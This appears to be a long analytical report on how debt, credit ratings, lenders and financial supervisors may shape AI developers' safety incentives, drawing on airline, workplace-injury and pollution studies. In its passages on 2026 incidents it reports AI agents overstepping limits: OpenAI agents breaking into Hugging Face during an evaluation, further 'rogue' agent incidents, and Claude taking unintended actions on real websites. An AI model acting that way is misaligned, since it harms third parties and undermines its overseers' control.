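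In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on safety work.

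Anthropic committed to only one part of the plan on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the speed of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and Amodei wrote that governments would have to support some forms of that coordination because they are legally difficult. He distinguished "pacing" from halting, since developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe.

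In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he doubts that companies should police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote.

The stock market filing gives investors little reason to expect a pause. Besides ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, it sets out a business plan that, in Mowshowitz's reading, depends on using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails at this, and plays down how much it would give up for safety. In the November 2 amendment, Rijo reports, Anthropic added that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting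 that definition could trigger extra safety rules, so Anthropic may soon have to choose between speed and caution.

Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He did not mention computing bills among his reasons.

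The fixed payments would still matter if Anthropic ever had to keep that promise. It can afford to pause development for a year, but if it stopped permanently, it would probably need to cancel or resell much of its computing capacity, because revenue from existing models would keep falling while the commitments ran on for years.

A joint slowdown would cost each company less than pausing alone, since customers would have fewer better models to switch to. If revenue fell by 10% instead of 50%, Anthropic's shortfall over twelve months would be about $30 billion instead of $57 billion. But every developer would then grow more slowly than its contracts require, and their suppliers and lenders could face losses at the same time.

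### Pressure to release and money to wait

Fixed payments put pressure on a developer to keep releasing models, and that pressure grows as its cash runs down. At Anthropic the pressure should be weak in late 2026 and could be much stronger in 2028, when the average monthly bill will be about two thirds higher. If revenue has fallen short of expectations by then, debt overhang could also make shareholders reluctant to pay for safety work that mainly protects creditors.

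A large reserve removes a company's excuse that a pause would bankrupt it, but doesn't give it a motive to pause. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

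Lenders could help by requiring a developer to hold a minimum amount of cash, and they have their own reason to do so because the cash makes repayment more likely. On the assumptions above, $57 billion would pay for a twelve-month pause at Anthropic.

However, an ordinary covenant of this kind prevents the company from spending the reserve, even on a pause. If Anthropic had started with $131 billion and promised never to hold less than $100 billion, a pause would have put it in breach after about six and a half months. For the company to use the reserve during a safety pause, the lenders would have to let the minimum fall when they would most want the company to keep the cash.

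## What bond prices, credit ratings and refusals to lend respond to

Even when a loan contract has no safety terms, lenders can respond to a developer's actions by selling its debt, charging more for the next loan or refusing to lend again. The clearest reactions so far followed news about sales, borrowing and construction delays. It is harder to tell how lenders reacted to the safety incidents of 2026, because the developers involved had almost no tradable debt.

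### Missed sales targets

On April 28, 2026, the price of debt linked to data centers fell after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for new users and sales. Investors had little OpenAI debt to sell, so they sold the debt of companies that depend on OpenAI. A Bloomberg report in Treasury & Risk gives the size of the moves.

| Debt | What happened on April 28 |
|---|---|
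| Five-year insurance against an Oracle default | The annual cost rose by as much as 0.07 percentage points, to about 1.77% of the insured debt |
| CoreWeave bond due in 2031 | The price hit a record low of 98.63 cents on the dollar, after CoreWeave had sold it at 100 and then at 102 |
| Edged Compute five-year bond | The price fell more than 1 cent, to 97.25, a week after the company sold the bond at 100 |
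| $14 billion of bonds for an Oracle data center in Michigan | The credit spread rose slightly |

These moves were small. The annual cost of default insurance is roughly the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the debt that lenders would lose. If they would lose 60%, a cost of 1.77% implies that Oracle has about a 3% chance of defaulting each year, and the rise on April 28 added about 0.12 percentage points to that implied chance. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

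Borrowing also continued. That week a Nevada data center project that expects Nvidia as its tenant sold $4.59 billion of junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade) at a yield of 6.74%, up from 5.9% on its previous bonds in February. The difference is about $39 million a year.

### Oracle's downgrade

Fortune (2025) wrote in December that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had become "a credit market barometer for AI risk". OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue, so bad news about OpenAI tends to lower the price of Oracle's debt.

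On July 9, 2026, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. PPC Land summarizes S&P's reasons:

- Oracle planned to spend $90 billion to $95 billion on data centers and equipment in the year to May 2027, when S&P had forecast $60 billion.
- S&P expected Oracle to use nearly $42 billion more cash than it brought in that year.
- Oracle had signed leases worth another $260 billion, which S&P counted when it assessed the company's debt.
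- If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle might be left with data centers that it could neither give up nor rent out on equally good terms.

Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in a widely followed US index, more than any non-financial company except Amazon, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. Another S&P downgrade would take Oracle's rating to junk, which would give some holders a reason to sell because their rules favor or require investment-grade debt.

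By early August, Oracle's bonds yielded 7% to 8%, a range more typical of junk bonds, according to a Reuters analysis by Ranganathan, *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. The cost of insuring them had recently reached 2.15%, the highest in 18 years, compared with about 0.8% for similar companies. Brad Briner, who oversees North Carolina's public pension investments, told Reuters that bond investors "get the downside risks but don't get as much upside", the complaint Jensen and Meckling predicted lenders would have. He was talking about Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, who has sometimes risked the whole company on a plan.

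### Local opposition in New Mexico

The best evidence that lenders respond to people outside the contract comes from Project Jupiter, a data center campus in New Mexico that Oracle plans to lease and use for OpenAI. About 20 banks lent the project roughly $18 billion in 2025. Residents fought it, and in summer 2026 the state land commissioner rejected part of its plans.

The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压* that on September 18, banks including Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Healthy loans usually trade close to 100 cents. At 90 cents, the $18 billion in loans had lost about $1.8 billion in market value, although a bank that kept its loan and was repaid in full would lose nothing.

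Six days later, news came out that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, reserving the right to delay payments because of events outside its control. Peck (2026), in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks*, reports that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose that day. Spreads on bonds for data centers leased to Oracle jumped, then narrowed somewhat by the end of the day. Oracle's bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar, though a price that low on such a long bond may partly reflect general interest rates.

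The notice affected lenders differently. The banks that financed the campus were counting on Oracle's rent, while Oracle's bondholders could be somewhat reassured that the company could avoid paying for an unfinished building. In November an unnamed seller was trying to sell about a dozen AI data center loans worth $500 million, including part of the loan for this campus, according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026).

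The residents had no contract with the banks, but their objections reached an official who could hold up the project, and the banks' loans lost value. Lenders might react the same way to an AI safety problem if it could lead a regulator to stop the borrower's income. The banks had limited influence, though, because they had already lent the money, and selling a loan passes the risk to somebody else without changing the project.

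### The safety incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On November 16, California sued over the break-in, alleging that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

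Ranganathan wrote about Oracle's debt in the month after the break-in, and Peck wrote about it the following month. Both attribute the price moves to borrowing, leases, delays and doubts about demand. Neither mentions the break-in or the safety of OpenAI's models, although Ranganathan lists Oracle's dependence on OpenAI among the risks.

| News | Reported move in AI debt |
|---|---|
| OpenAI misses targets, April 28 | Default insurance on Oracle up by as much as 0.07 points; CoreWeave and Edged Compute bonds at record lows |
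| S&P cuts Oracle's rating, July 9 | Default insurance up to 2.15% and bond yields at 7% to 8% by early August |
| Opposition and delays in New Mexico, September | Project loans at 89 to 91 cents; default insurance on Oracle up on September 24 |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | None that Ranganathan or Peck connects to it |

Debt prices are poor evidence of whether lenders ignored the break-in. OpenAI had not drawn on its bank credit line when it last reported on the line in March, and an undrawn credit line has no daily price. Anthropic had no debt on its balance sheet at the end of June. SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta have bonds outstanding, but each has large businesses that could repay them after an accident at its AI division.

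The cost of insuring Oracle's debt is a poor substitute for a price on OpenAI itself. Suppose an incident raises the yearly chance that OpenAI collapses by 0.1 percentage points, that Oracle would default in half of those cases, and that its lenders would then lose 60% of their money. The cost of insurance should rise by 0.03 points, which is less than half the move on April 28 and too small to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. If the incident raised the chance of collapse by 2 points, the cost should rise by 0.6 points, which would be hard to miss. A steady price after an incident could therefore rule out a belief among traders that OpenAI was in serious danger, but not a smaller worry.

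Other news overlapped with the incidents. S&P downgraded Oracle in the same month as the break-in, so we can't tell from the higher price in early August how much either event mattered. Dubitsky (2026), who thinks Oracle's ratings are six notches too high, reports in *AI Patient Zero* that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had reached about 3% by November 12. The lawsuit can't explain that figure because California filed it four days later. The October disclosures and the trouble in New Mexico both came before November 12, so either could have contributed.

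Lenders may also have judged, reasonably, that the incidents would cost OpenAI little. Investors were reportedly still buying its shares in November. Prices would move only if lenders saw the incidents as warnings of a worse one.

### What rating agencies count

Rating agencies publish at least some of their reasons, which gives another view of what lenders care about. S&P Global Ratings' summary of *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) lists the main things it monitors at six large AI spenders, including SpaceX: whether AI earns money, whether demand lasts, whether the industry overbuilds, and how to treat debt-like commitments. The list does not include safety, legal liability or regulation. S&P expects all six companies to spend more cash than they bring in during 2026 and 2027.

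The agencies' published tests for Oracle are also financial. According to Ranganathan, S&P could downgrade Oracle again if its debt stays above 4.5 times earnings, and the agency's analyst expects a peak of 4.4. Fitch set its limit at 3.5 times, or 4 if rents are included. Moody's cited high debt and negative cash flow as the reasons for its negative outlook, meaning a downgrade is more likely than usual. On November 2, after the October disclosures, Moody's kept both its Baa2 rating and that outlook, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026).

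The rating agency KBRA has a similar concern about the sector. In *AI Credit*, it singles out the growth of commitments that do not appear on balance sheets, such as long leases that have yet to begin.

Safety could still affect a rating indirectly. PPC Land reports that S&P might lower Oracle's rating if it took a negative view of the whole AI industry. A severe accident followed by strict regulation could lead S&P to take that view, but it would be reacting after people had been hurt.

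Under S&P's reasoning, a developer's caution could even raise credit risk. The agency wrote that OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle depends partly on its models remaining market leaders. If a rival overtook OpenAI while it held back its best model for six months of tests, S&P could see a greater risk that Oracle wouldn't be paid. S&P also tracks OpenAI's commitments to data center owners and chipmakers as a guide to its prospects, so a developer that signed fewer contracts because it wanted to slow down could look much like one that was losing customers.

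Whether a rating agency should consider a catastrophic accident depends on how likely the accident is. In S&P's long-run records, roughly 0.15% of companies rated BBB and 0.6% of those rated BB default within a year. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of an accident that bankrupted it would be riskier than a typical BB company even if its finances were perfect. An agency that rates a developer BB or higher must think the chance is well below 1%, or must be leaving such accidents out of its rating. This calculation excludes accidents that badly hurt other people but leave the developer able to pay its debts.

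### Anthropic's rating

In June 2026, KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. Neither company announced the rating, which became known in October when the Financial Times obtained documents about it.

Anthropic gave the rating agency KBRA its revenue, its adjusted operating income and a forecast for the second quarter, EconoTimes reports. The company did not provide free cash flow or earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, so KBRA estimated them. KBRA used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. The press accounts don't explain what went into the score, so it may have included legal or regulatory risk. KBRA also lacked the detailed terms of the notes that Anthropic can give Broadcom in place of rent, according to *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, 许's account of the Financial Times report. Those notes could reach $42 billion, more than nine times the debt that the rating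 was meant to cover.

That debt was about $4.4 billion of junior notes, part of the $35 billion chip financing by Apollo and Blackstone. The junior notes yielded about 8.5%, while the senior notes that Broadcom backs paid 5.75%. The gap of 2.75 percentage points is the nearest thing to a market price for Anthropic's credit risk, though it also covers the risk that used chips sell at low prices. On $4.4 billion, the gap adds about $121 million a year in interest. If junior lenders expected to lose half their money in a default, it would compensate them for a default risk of about 5.5% a year, from any cause. Investors agreed to this price before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the price can't reflect their reaction to the break-in.

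The larger agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, had yet to rate Anthropic when it went public. Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that bankers for the two companies had been pressing for investment-grade ratings since at least early September. 鲍 explains in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* that the bankers wanted BBB-, the rating Oracle had just fallen to, because it would let the developers sell bonds to insurers and other cautious investors. The companies' shares, worth close to a trillion dollars, helped their case by giving lenders a large cushion, but the developers were still spending more than they earned, which counted against them.

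By that argument, a developer with almost no debt should be a very safe borrower. In Merton's model, a company worth 100 that owes 1 will almost never default. But the developer looks much more indebted if an agency counts its computing contracts as debt, as S&P did with Oracle's leases. OpenAI's reported $665 billion of computing contracts equals about 53% of its valuation, while its bank credit equals well under 1%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI would pay for the computing over many years and could resell some of it. Still, it helps explain why an agency might worry about a company that has borrowed so little.

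In October, Blackstone told its investors that Anthropic could get a junk rating after its share offering, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). Blackstone had earlier expected an investment-grade rating. Anthropic had disclosed on October 9 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in a prospectus filed on October 26 it had told investors to expect heavy use of cash for the foreseeable future. The article mentions the cash use but not the incidents, and it doesn't give Blackstone's reason for lowering its expectation.

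By late November, investment managers expected a BB rating, one step below KBRA's. *Anthropic-Schulden* (Seyfferth, 2026) attributes this prediction to The Wall Street Journal and, like Radar Digital, reports it alongside Anthropic's long-term commitments.

A better rating would weaken lenders' influence over a developer by giving it more sources of money and sometimes by ending restrictions in its loans. Companies usually pay for their own ratings, which gives agencies some reason to be generous. Investors can disagree with a rating. SpaceX's bonds, for example, soon traded at wider spreads than their rating implied, according to 鲍.

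### When lenders refuse or ask for more

Lenders have turned down AI projects or insisted on better terms several times since late 2025. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl had backed out of funding a $10 billion Oracle data center for OpenAI over concerns about Oracle's spending commitments and rising debt. Blue Owl told Reuters that its decision had nothing to do with Oracle's debt.

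Financing for the project, the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, took about four more months to arrange. The investment bank TD Cowen reported in April 2026 that US banks were pulling back from Oracle's data centers because they doubted that demand for AI would last. Banks also have limits on how much they can lend to one company, and partners of Oracle had borrowed at least $72 billion for its data centers. The bond fund manager Pimco eventually bought about $10 billion of the roughly $14 billion of bonds, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund*.

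The bonds pay 7.5% interest for 19.5 years, which is about $1.05 billion a year until repayment of the principal begins. Pimco's purchase shows why one lender's refusal may not stop a project. Blue Owl and the banks could delay it and make it more expensive, but they couldn't stop another lender from financing it.

Smaller borrowers have had less choice. CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions to borrow in September 2026, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. In October, a $5 billion debt deal for a project in Norway that Anthropic backs came with high interest rates and a provision tied to a credit rating, according to *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026). Such provisions usually change the interest rate or other terms if a rating falls or fails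 to reach a set level. The Michigan bonds and a $10 billion Oracle credit line also have terms linked to Oracle's rating, Ranganathan reports.

SoftBank wanted to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares but had to settle for $6 billion because lenders found it hard to value a private company, according to 董 (2026), in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级*. It got an $11.9 billion bank loan in September, so this objection did not cut it off from credit for long.

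None of the reasons reported for Blue Owl, the US banks or SoftBank's lenders concerned model safety. A bank may have had such a concern and kept it private, since lenders seldom explain a refusal in full and "we have lent enough to Oracle" is easier to tell a client. But a developer can't respond to a concern it hasn't heard. If OpenAI believes the banks object to its spending, that gives it a reason to change its spending but not how it tests models.

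The threat of a lower rating has affected Oracle more visibly than any single refusal to lend. PPC Land reports that Oracle sold $5 billion of convertible preferred stock in February 2026, planned to sell $20 billion of shares, and began requiring some customers to pay in advance. S&P took these steps as signs that Oracle wanted to stay investment grade. Oracle's reported earnings are about $30 billion a year, so borrowing only about $3 billion more would raise its ratio of debt to earnings by 0.1. A company so close to S&P's limit has to fund its data centers without more debt or build fewer of them.

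So far Oracle has mostly found other funding, and its planned spending rose even as its credit rating fell. Lenders would slow construction more if share prices also fell, because companies like Oracle could not then easily replace debt by selling shares.

Slower construction might reduce tail safety risk by giving everyone more time before the most capable models arrive. But when lenders pull back because they doubt demand, careful and reckless developers both lose access to computing. The largest technology companies can keep building from their own income and may gain ground, whether or not they test their models more thoroughly than others.

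### What financial supervisors examine

Financial supervisors could in principle push lenders to look more closely at AI developers, since they already tell banks to control many other risks. But their published warnings are mainly about losses spreading through the financial system.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the largest technology companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that if share prices fell sharply, losses on lending to AI companies could threaten financial stability. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2025 focused more on shares and on how much of the US market depended on a few large technology companies.

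The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial supervisors from the major economies, came closer to addressing safety in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The report studied what could go wrong when banks use AI, including their dependence on a few suppliers. A bank that follows its advice might ask a developer hard questions before using its model, but the bank's lending department could finance the same developer without asking any of them.

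Limits on lending to a single company illustrate the difference. They protect a bank from losing too much on one borrower, and they apply in the same way whether a developer has excellent safeguards or none. A supervisor worried about a collapse in AI spending would want to know how much each bank had lent, to whom, and who would pay if the borrower couldn't, and would learn little more about that from how a developer monitors its agents.

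### Do lenders expect the state to rescue them?

Lenders have less reason to watch a borrower if they think the government will repay them when the borrower fails. In the earlier example, a developer chose a plan with a 10% chance of disaster, and a lender owed 40 asked for about 44.4 to cover that risk. If the lender thought the government would pay the debt in half of all disasters, it would need to ask for only about 42.1. The developer would then keep more of the gain from the risky plan, and taxpayers would bear part of the loss.

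The question of government support became public on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She said the same day that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had muddied her point. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier AI companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

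Such promises are hard to keep in a crisis, and lenders know this. Sacks's argument is strongest when a single developer fails, perhaps after an accident that its rivals avoided. It is weaker if falling demand hurts all developers at once and the losses reach pension funds and insurers. Lenders therefore have more reason to hope for a rescue after an industry-wide slump than after one company's accident.

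Judging by market prices, lenders do not seem to be relying on a rescue, at least for Oracle and its data centers. Lenders who were sure of a rescue would have no reason to pay 3% a year to insure Oracle's debt, or to sell the New Mexico loans for 90 cents on the dollar. They might still expect partial help, since these prices could have been worse without that hope. OpenAI and Anthropic have too little traded debt for a similar test.

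## How debt has affected safety in other industries

AI developers have not borrowed heavily for long enough to show whether debt makes a company more careful or less. Airlines, factories and chemical plants have decades of records, and economists have compared their finances with their accidents, injuries, recalls and pollution. In most of these studies, safety got worse when companies owed more or ran short of cash.

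### Three kinds of financial trouble

High debt, a shortage of cash and bankruptcy often occur together, but they can affect safety differently. A company with high debt, also called high leverage, owes a lot compared with what it owns. A company short of cash can't pay for everything worth doing, whether or not it has borrowed. In a bankruptcy, a court stops most creditors from collecting while the company reorganizes or closes.

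A study that finds more accidents at indebted companies may have measured the effect of a cash shortage rather than of debt itself, because interest payments use up cash and companies that run short often borrow. Debt and pressure on cash can also occur separately. In 2026 Oracle had very high debt but could still raise money, while OpenAI had almost no debt but spent more than it earned.

### Airline profits and accidents

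Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits of 35 large US passenger airlines with their accidents from 1957 to 1986. She defined an accident as any event that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Because accidents can themselves reduce profits, she used each airline's profits from the year before. She also allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, and the risks of flying abroad or in Alaska.

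In Rose's data, an airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42, or one fewer accident in every 4 million flights. The estimate was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average record, so the pattern probably doesn't just reflect good managers producing both profits and safety.

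The effect seemed strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the six largest. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may supervise them more tightly.

Her main result concerns profitability rather than debt, because operating margin is calculated before interest is deducted. For 1981 to 1986, she also had reports of incidents, which are hazards that did not end in an accident, and could test whether they were related to interest coverage (earnings divided by the interest due). If debt payments made airlines less safe, airlines with better coverage should have had fewer incidents. This was true of medium and large airlines, but small airlines with better coverage reported more incidents. Taken together, the estimated effects of coverage were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

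A later study suggests that falling short of a target may matter as much for safety as low profits. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

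An airline that is close to its profit goal might reach it by cutting maintenance, while one that is far short would gain little from doing so. Madsen doubts that managers make this trade-off consciously. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic could similarly tempt the company to cut back on safety when it is close to meeting them.

### Workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts. Their data covered 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies, with about 4.1 injuries a year per 100 employees.

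The main estimate comes from comparing each workplace with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between workplaces, such as heavy machinery that injures people and also makes good collateral for a loan. When a company's debt was higher by an amount equal to 22% of its assets, the injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher. In a workforce of 10,000, that would mean about 23 injuries on top of the usual 413. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

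Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries, but debt in later years had no relation to them, so the injuries probably did not cause the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against treating this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. Worsening management, for example, could increase both debt and injuries.

When the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, they found no clear relation between injuries and how much cash the company held. To test the effect of cash more directly, they studied three events that left some companies with more or less of it. The table shows their main estimates as percentages of the average injury rate.

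| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Companies with foreign profits gained | Down about 2.4% | The effect was not statistically significant in one test that compared workplaces within the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Companies with a lot of debt due within a year lost | Up about 2.8% | Injury trends already differed between the two groups before the crisis |
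| Oil price changes, 2002–2009 | Oil producers gained when prices rose, and could spend the money on their other businesses | Down about 2.2% for each doubling of the price | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 companies, were exposed |

These changes are small partly because the tax holiday and the crisis changed companies' cash flow only modestly. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets would change its injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. This is an extrapolation, since the two events changed cash flow by less than a third of that amount.

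The tax holiday and the oil price had larger effects at companies with more debt, so debt seems to make a shortage of cash more dangerous. The repayment date also matters. During the credit crisis, a company whose loans fell due in 2008 would have had to find the money while lenders were refusing to lend, but a company with the same total debt due later would not.

In an earlier study, Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of US workplace safety rules, which would fit Jensen's view that debt disciplines managers. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study used a small sample and did not compare each workplace with itself over time. They add that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

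### Product recalls

Customers may also face more danger when a manufacturer is in financial trouble. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher chance of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

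The researchers used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries to help separate cause from coincidence. They also found more recalls at companies that had more debt due when the financial crisis began, much as Cohn and Wardlaw found for injuries.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger because they count only defects that somebody found and acted on. A company short of cash might put off an expensive recall, which would make its products look safer than they are.

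### Pollution and people outside the contract

Pollution is the closest of these harms to tail safety risk, because it can hurt people who neither work for the company nor buy from it. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied toxic releases by listed US companies, using government data from 1990 to 2014. They examined three events that made money easier to get:

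- The 2004 tax holiday, which Cohn and Wardlaw also used, so the two studies are not fully independent.
- Increases in the value of companies' real estate, which they could use as collateral for more borrowing.
- Inflows to mutual funds, which pushed up some share prices and made it easier for those companies to sell shares.

Toxic releases fell by 8% to 18% after these events, and by about 14% on average. By contrast, companies short of money cut their spending on pollution control by 14%, or about $7.1 million a year for an average company. Xu and Kim combine this with a government estimate that each dollar cut from pollution control costs society $60, which implies that the average company saved $7.1 million and caused $428 million of harm. The harm figure is rough because it applies one national estimate to very different chemicals and places.

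The companies cut cleanup spending where they expected the least punishment. In areas that failed national air quality standards, where penalties are heavier, they released 30% less pollution on average. They moved cleanup money to those areas and spent less elsewhere. Shortages of money also had a larger effect among small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, and when enforcement was weak.

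Being able to borrow can reduce pollution, even if having to repay old loans increases it. *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility* (Goetz, 2018) found that toxic emissions fell at plants whose owners benefited more from a change in US monetary policy that made financing easier. Those plants were also more likely to take steps to control pollution.

*Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Gong and Wang, 2023) studied state laws that strengthen lenders' claims on assets a company has moved into a special purpose vehicle (SPV). Companies that gained better access to debt through these laws reduced their toxic emissions, and those that used SPVs reduced them more. Better access to debt also encouraged companies to invest in environmental technology.

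Borrowed money may still be less useful for this purpose than money a company can keep. *Government Environmental Financial Assistance and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Cincotta and Koester, 2026) examined nearly $43 billion of US government support for environmentally friendly activities. Companies that received subsidies later did more to reduce non-toxic waste, but those that received loans did not.

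### Near and after insolvency

Debt may affect safety most when a company owes more than it owns. Cohn and Wardlaw report that Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, found some evidence that debt affected the chance of an accident, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded the book value of their assets.

This fits the theory of debt overhang, but such an airline is probably also short of cash, so its managers might skip maintenance even if shareholders would gain from having it done.

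Phillips and Sertsios's *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013) compared how financial distress and bankruptcy affected airlines' lost baggage and late flights. Service got worse in distress, but bankruptcy affected it differently. One possible reason is that a bankrupt airline no longer has to pay most of its old debts on time, so it may have more to spend on service than an airline trying to avoid bankruptcy. Lost baggage and late flights don't measure safety, however, and airlines may let punctuality slip before they cut maintenance.

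Lenders may add to the pressure on safety well before a borrower goes bankrupt. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links more workplace injuries to the cost-cutting that lenders impose after a borrower breaches a loan covenant.

### Why companies cut prevention first

Lenders respond at once when a company misses an interest payment, but skipping a training course may have no consequences for years. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that when cash is short, "you often end up servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims", meaning spending whose value is hard to measure or only appears later.

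Preventing accidents often takes production time as well as money. Factories lock faulty machines until someone repairs them, and the aluminum company Alcoa limited forklifts on one production floor to four miles an hour. A manager can relax such rules without buying or selling anything. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, so an investor reading the accounts is unlikely to notice a cut.

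Suppose a company has $12 million in cash and must repay $10 million this month. Spending $4 million on maintenance would prevent accidents that would otherwise cost the company $6 million over the next five years. Shareholders would gain from the maintenance, but the company can't pay for both the maintenance and the repayment, so it will skip the maintenance unless it can borrow another $2 million. This differs from debt overhang, in which shareholders would refuse to pay for the maintenance even if the company had the cash.

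Cutting injury prevention can hurt a company's own investors. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000 through lost production, higher insurance premiums and the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. They advise caution with the figure because it rests on many assumptions.

Companies can also cut costs too far when they aren't short of money. In 2005, when BP was one of the world's most profitable companies, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs.

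### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have the same reason to cut prevention. Testing a model and monitoring agents take staff and computing power that could otherwise produce income, and the benefit may be that an accident never happens. A developer could shorten its tests to save money without outsiders noticing.

Anthropic has a large cash reserve, so it has little need to cut back on safety in late 2026. The evidence from airlines would be more worrying if that reserve ran low, though falling profits had no clear effect on safety at the largest airlines in Rose's study. Leading AI developers can raise money at least as easily as those airlines could, but they face much less inspection. If close supervision was what protected passengers, the result for large airlines gives little reassurance about AI.

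Some of the developers' suppliers look more like the companies in these studies. CoreWeave, for example, has borrowed heavily and guards servers that may hold copies of its customers' model weights. If a supplier short of cash put off a security upgrade, the weights might be easier to steal. Under CoreWeave's May 2026 loan, running costs are paid before interest, which should protect routine security work but perhaps not a large upgrade.

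More money might also make an AI developer more dangerous. An airline can spend extra cash on better maintenance of much the same planes, whereas an AI developer can spend it on training a more capable model. A shortage of cash could lead the developer to test less but also to delay its next model, and the delay might reduce tail safety risk more than the reduced testing increases it. The airline and workplace studies can't show which effect is larger, because they cover mature industries whose products change slowly.

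The studies also depend on having many accidents to count. Rose's data contained about 980 accidents, roughly 120 of them fatal, and her main estimate was still uncertain. If each of five AI developers had a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, researchers would wait about 20 years on average for the first one. They could not measure a 7% change in that risk by counting catastrophes alone.

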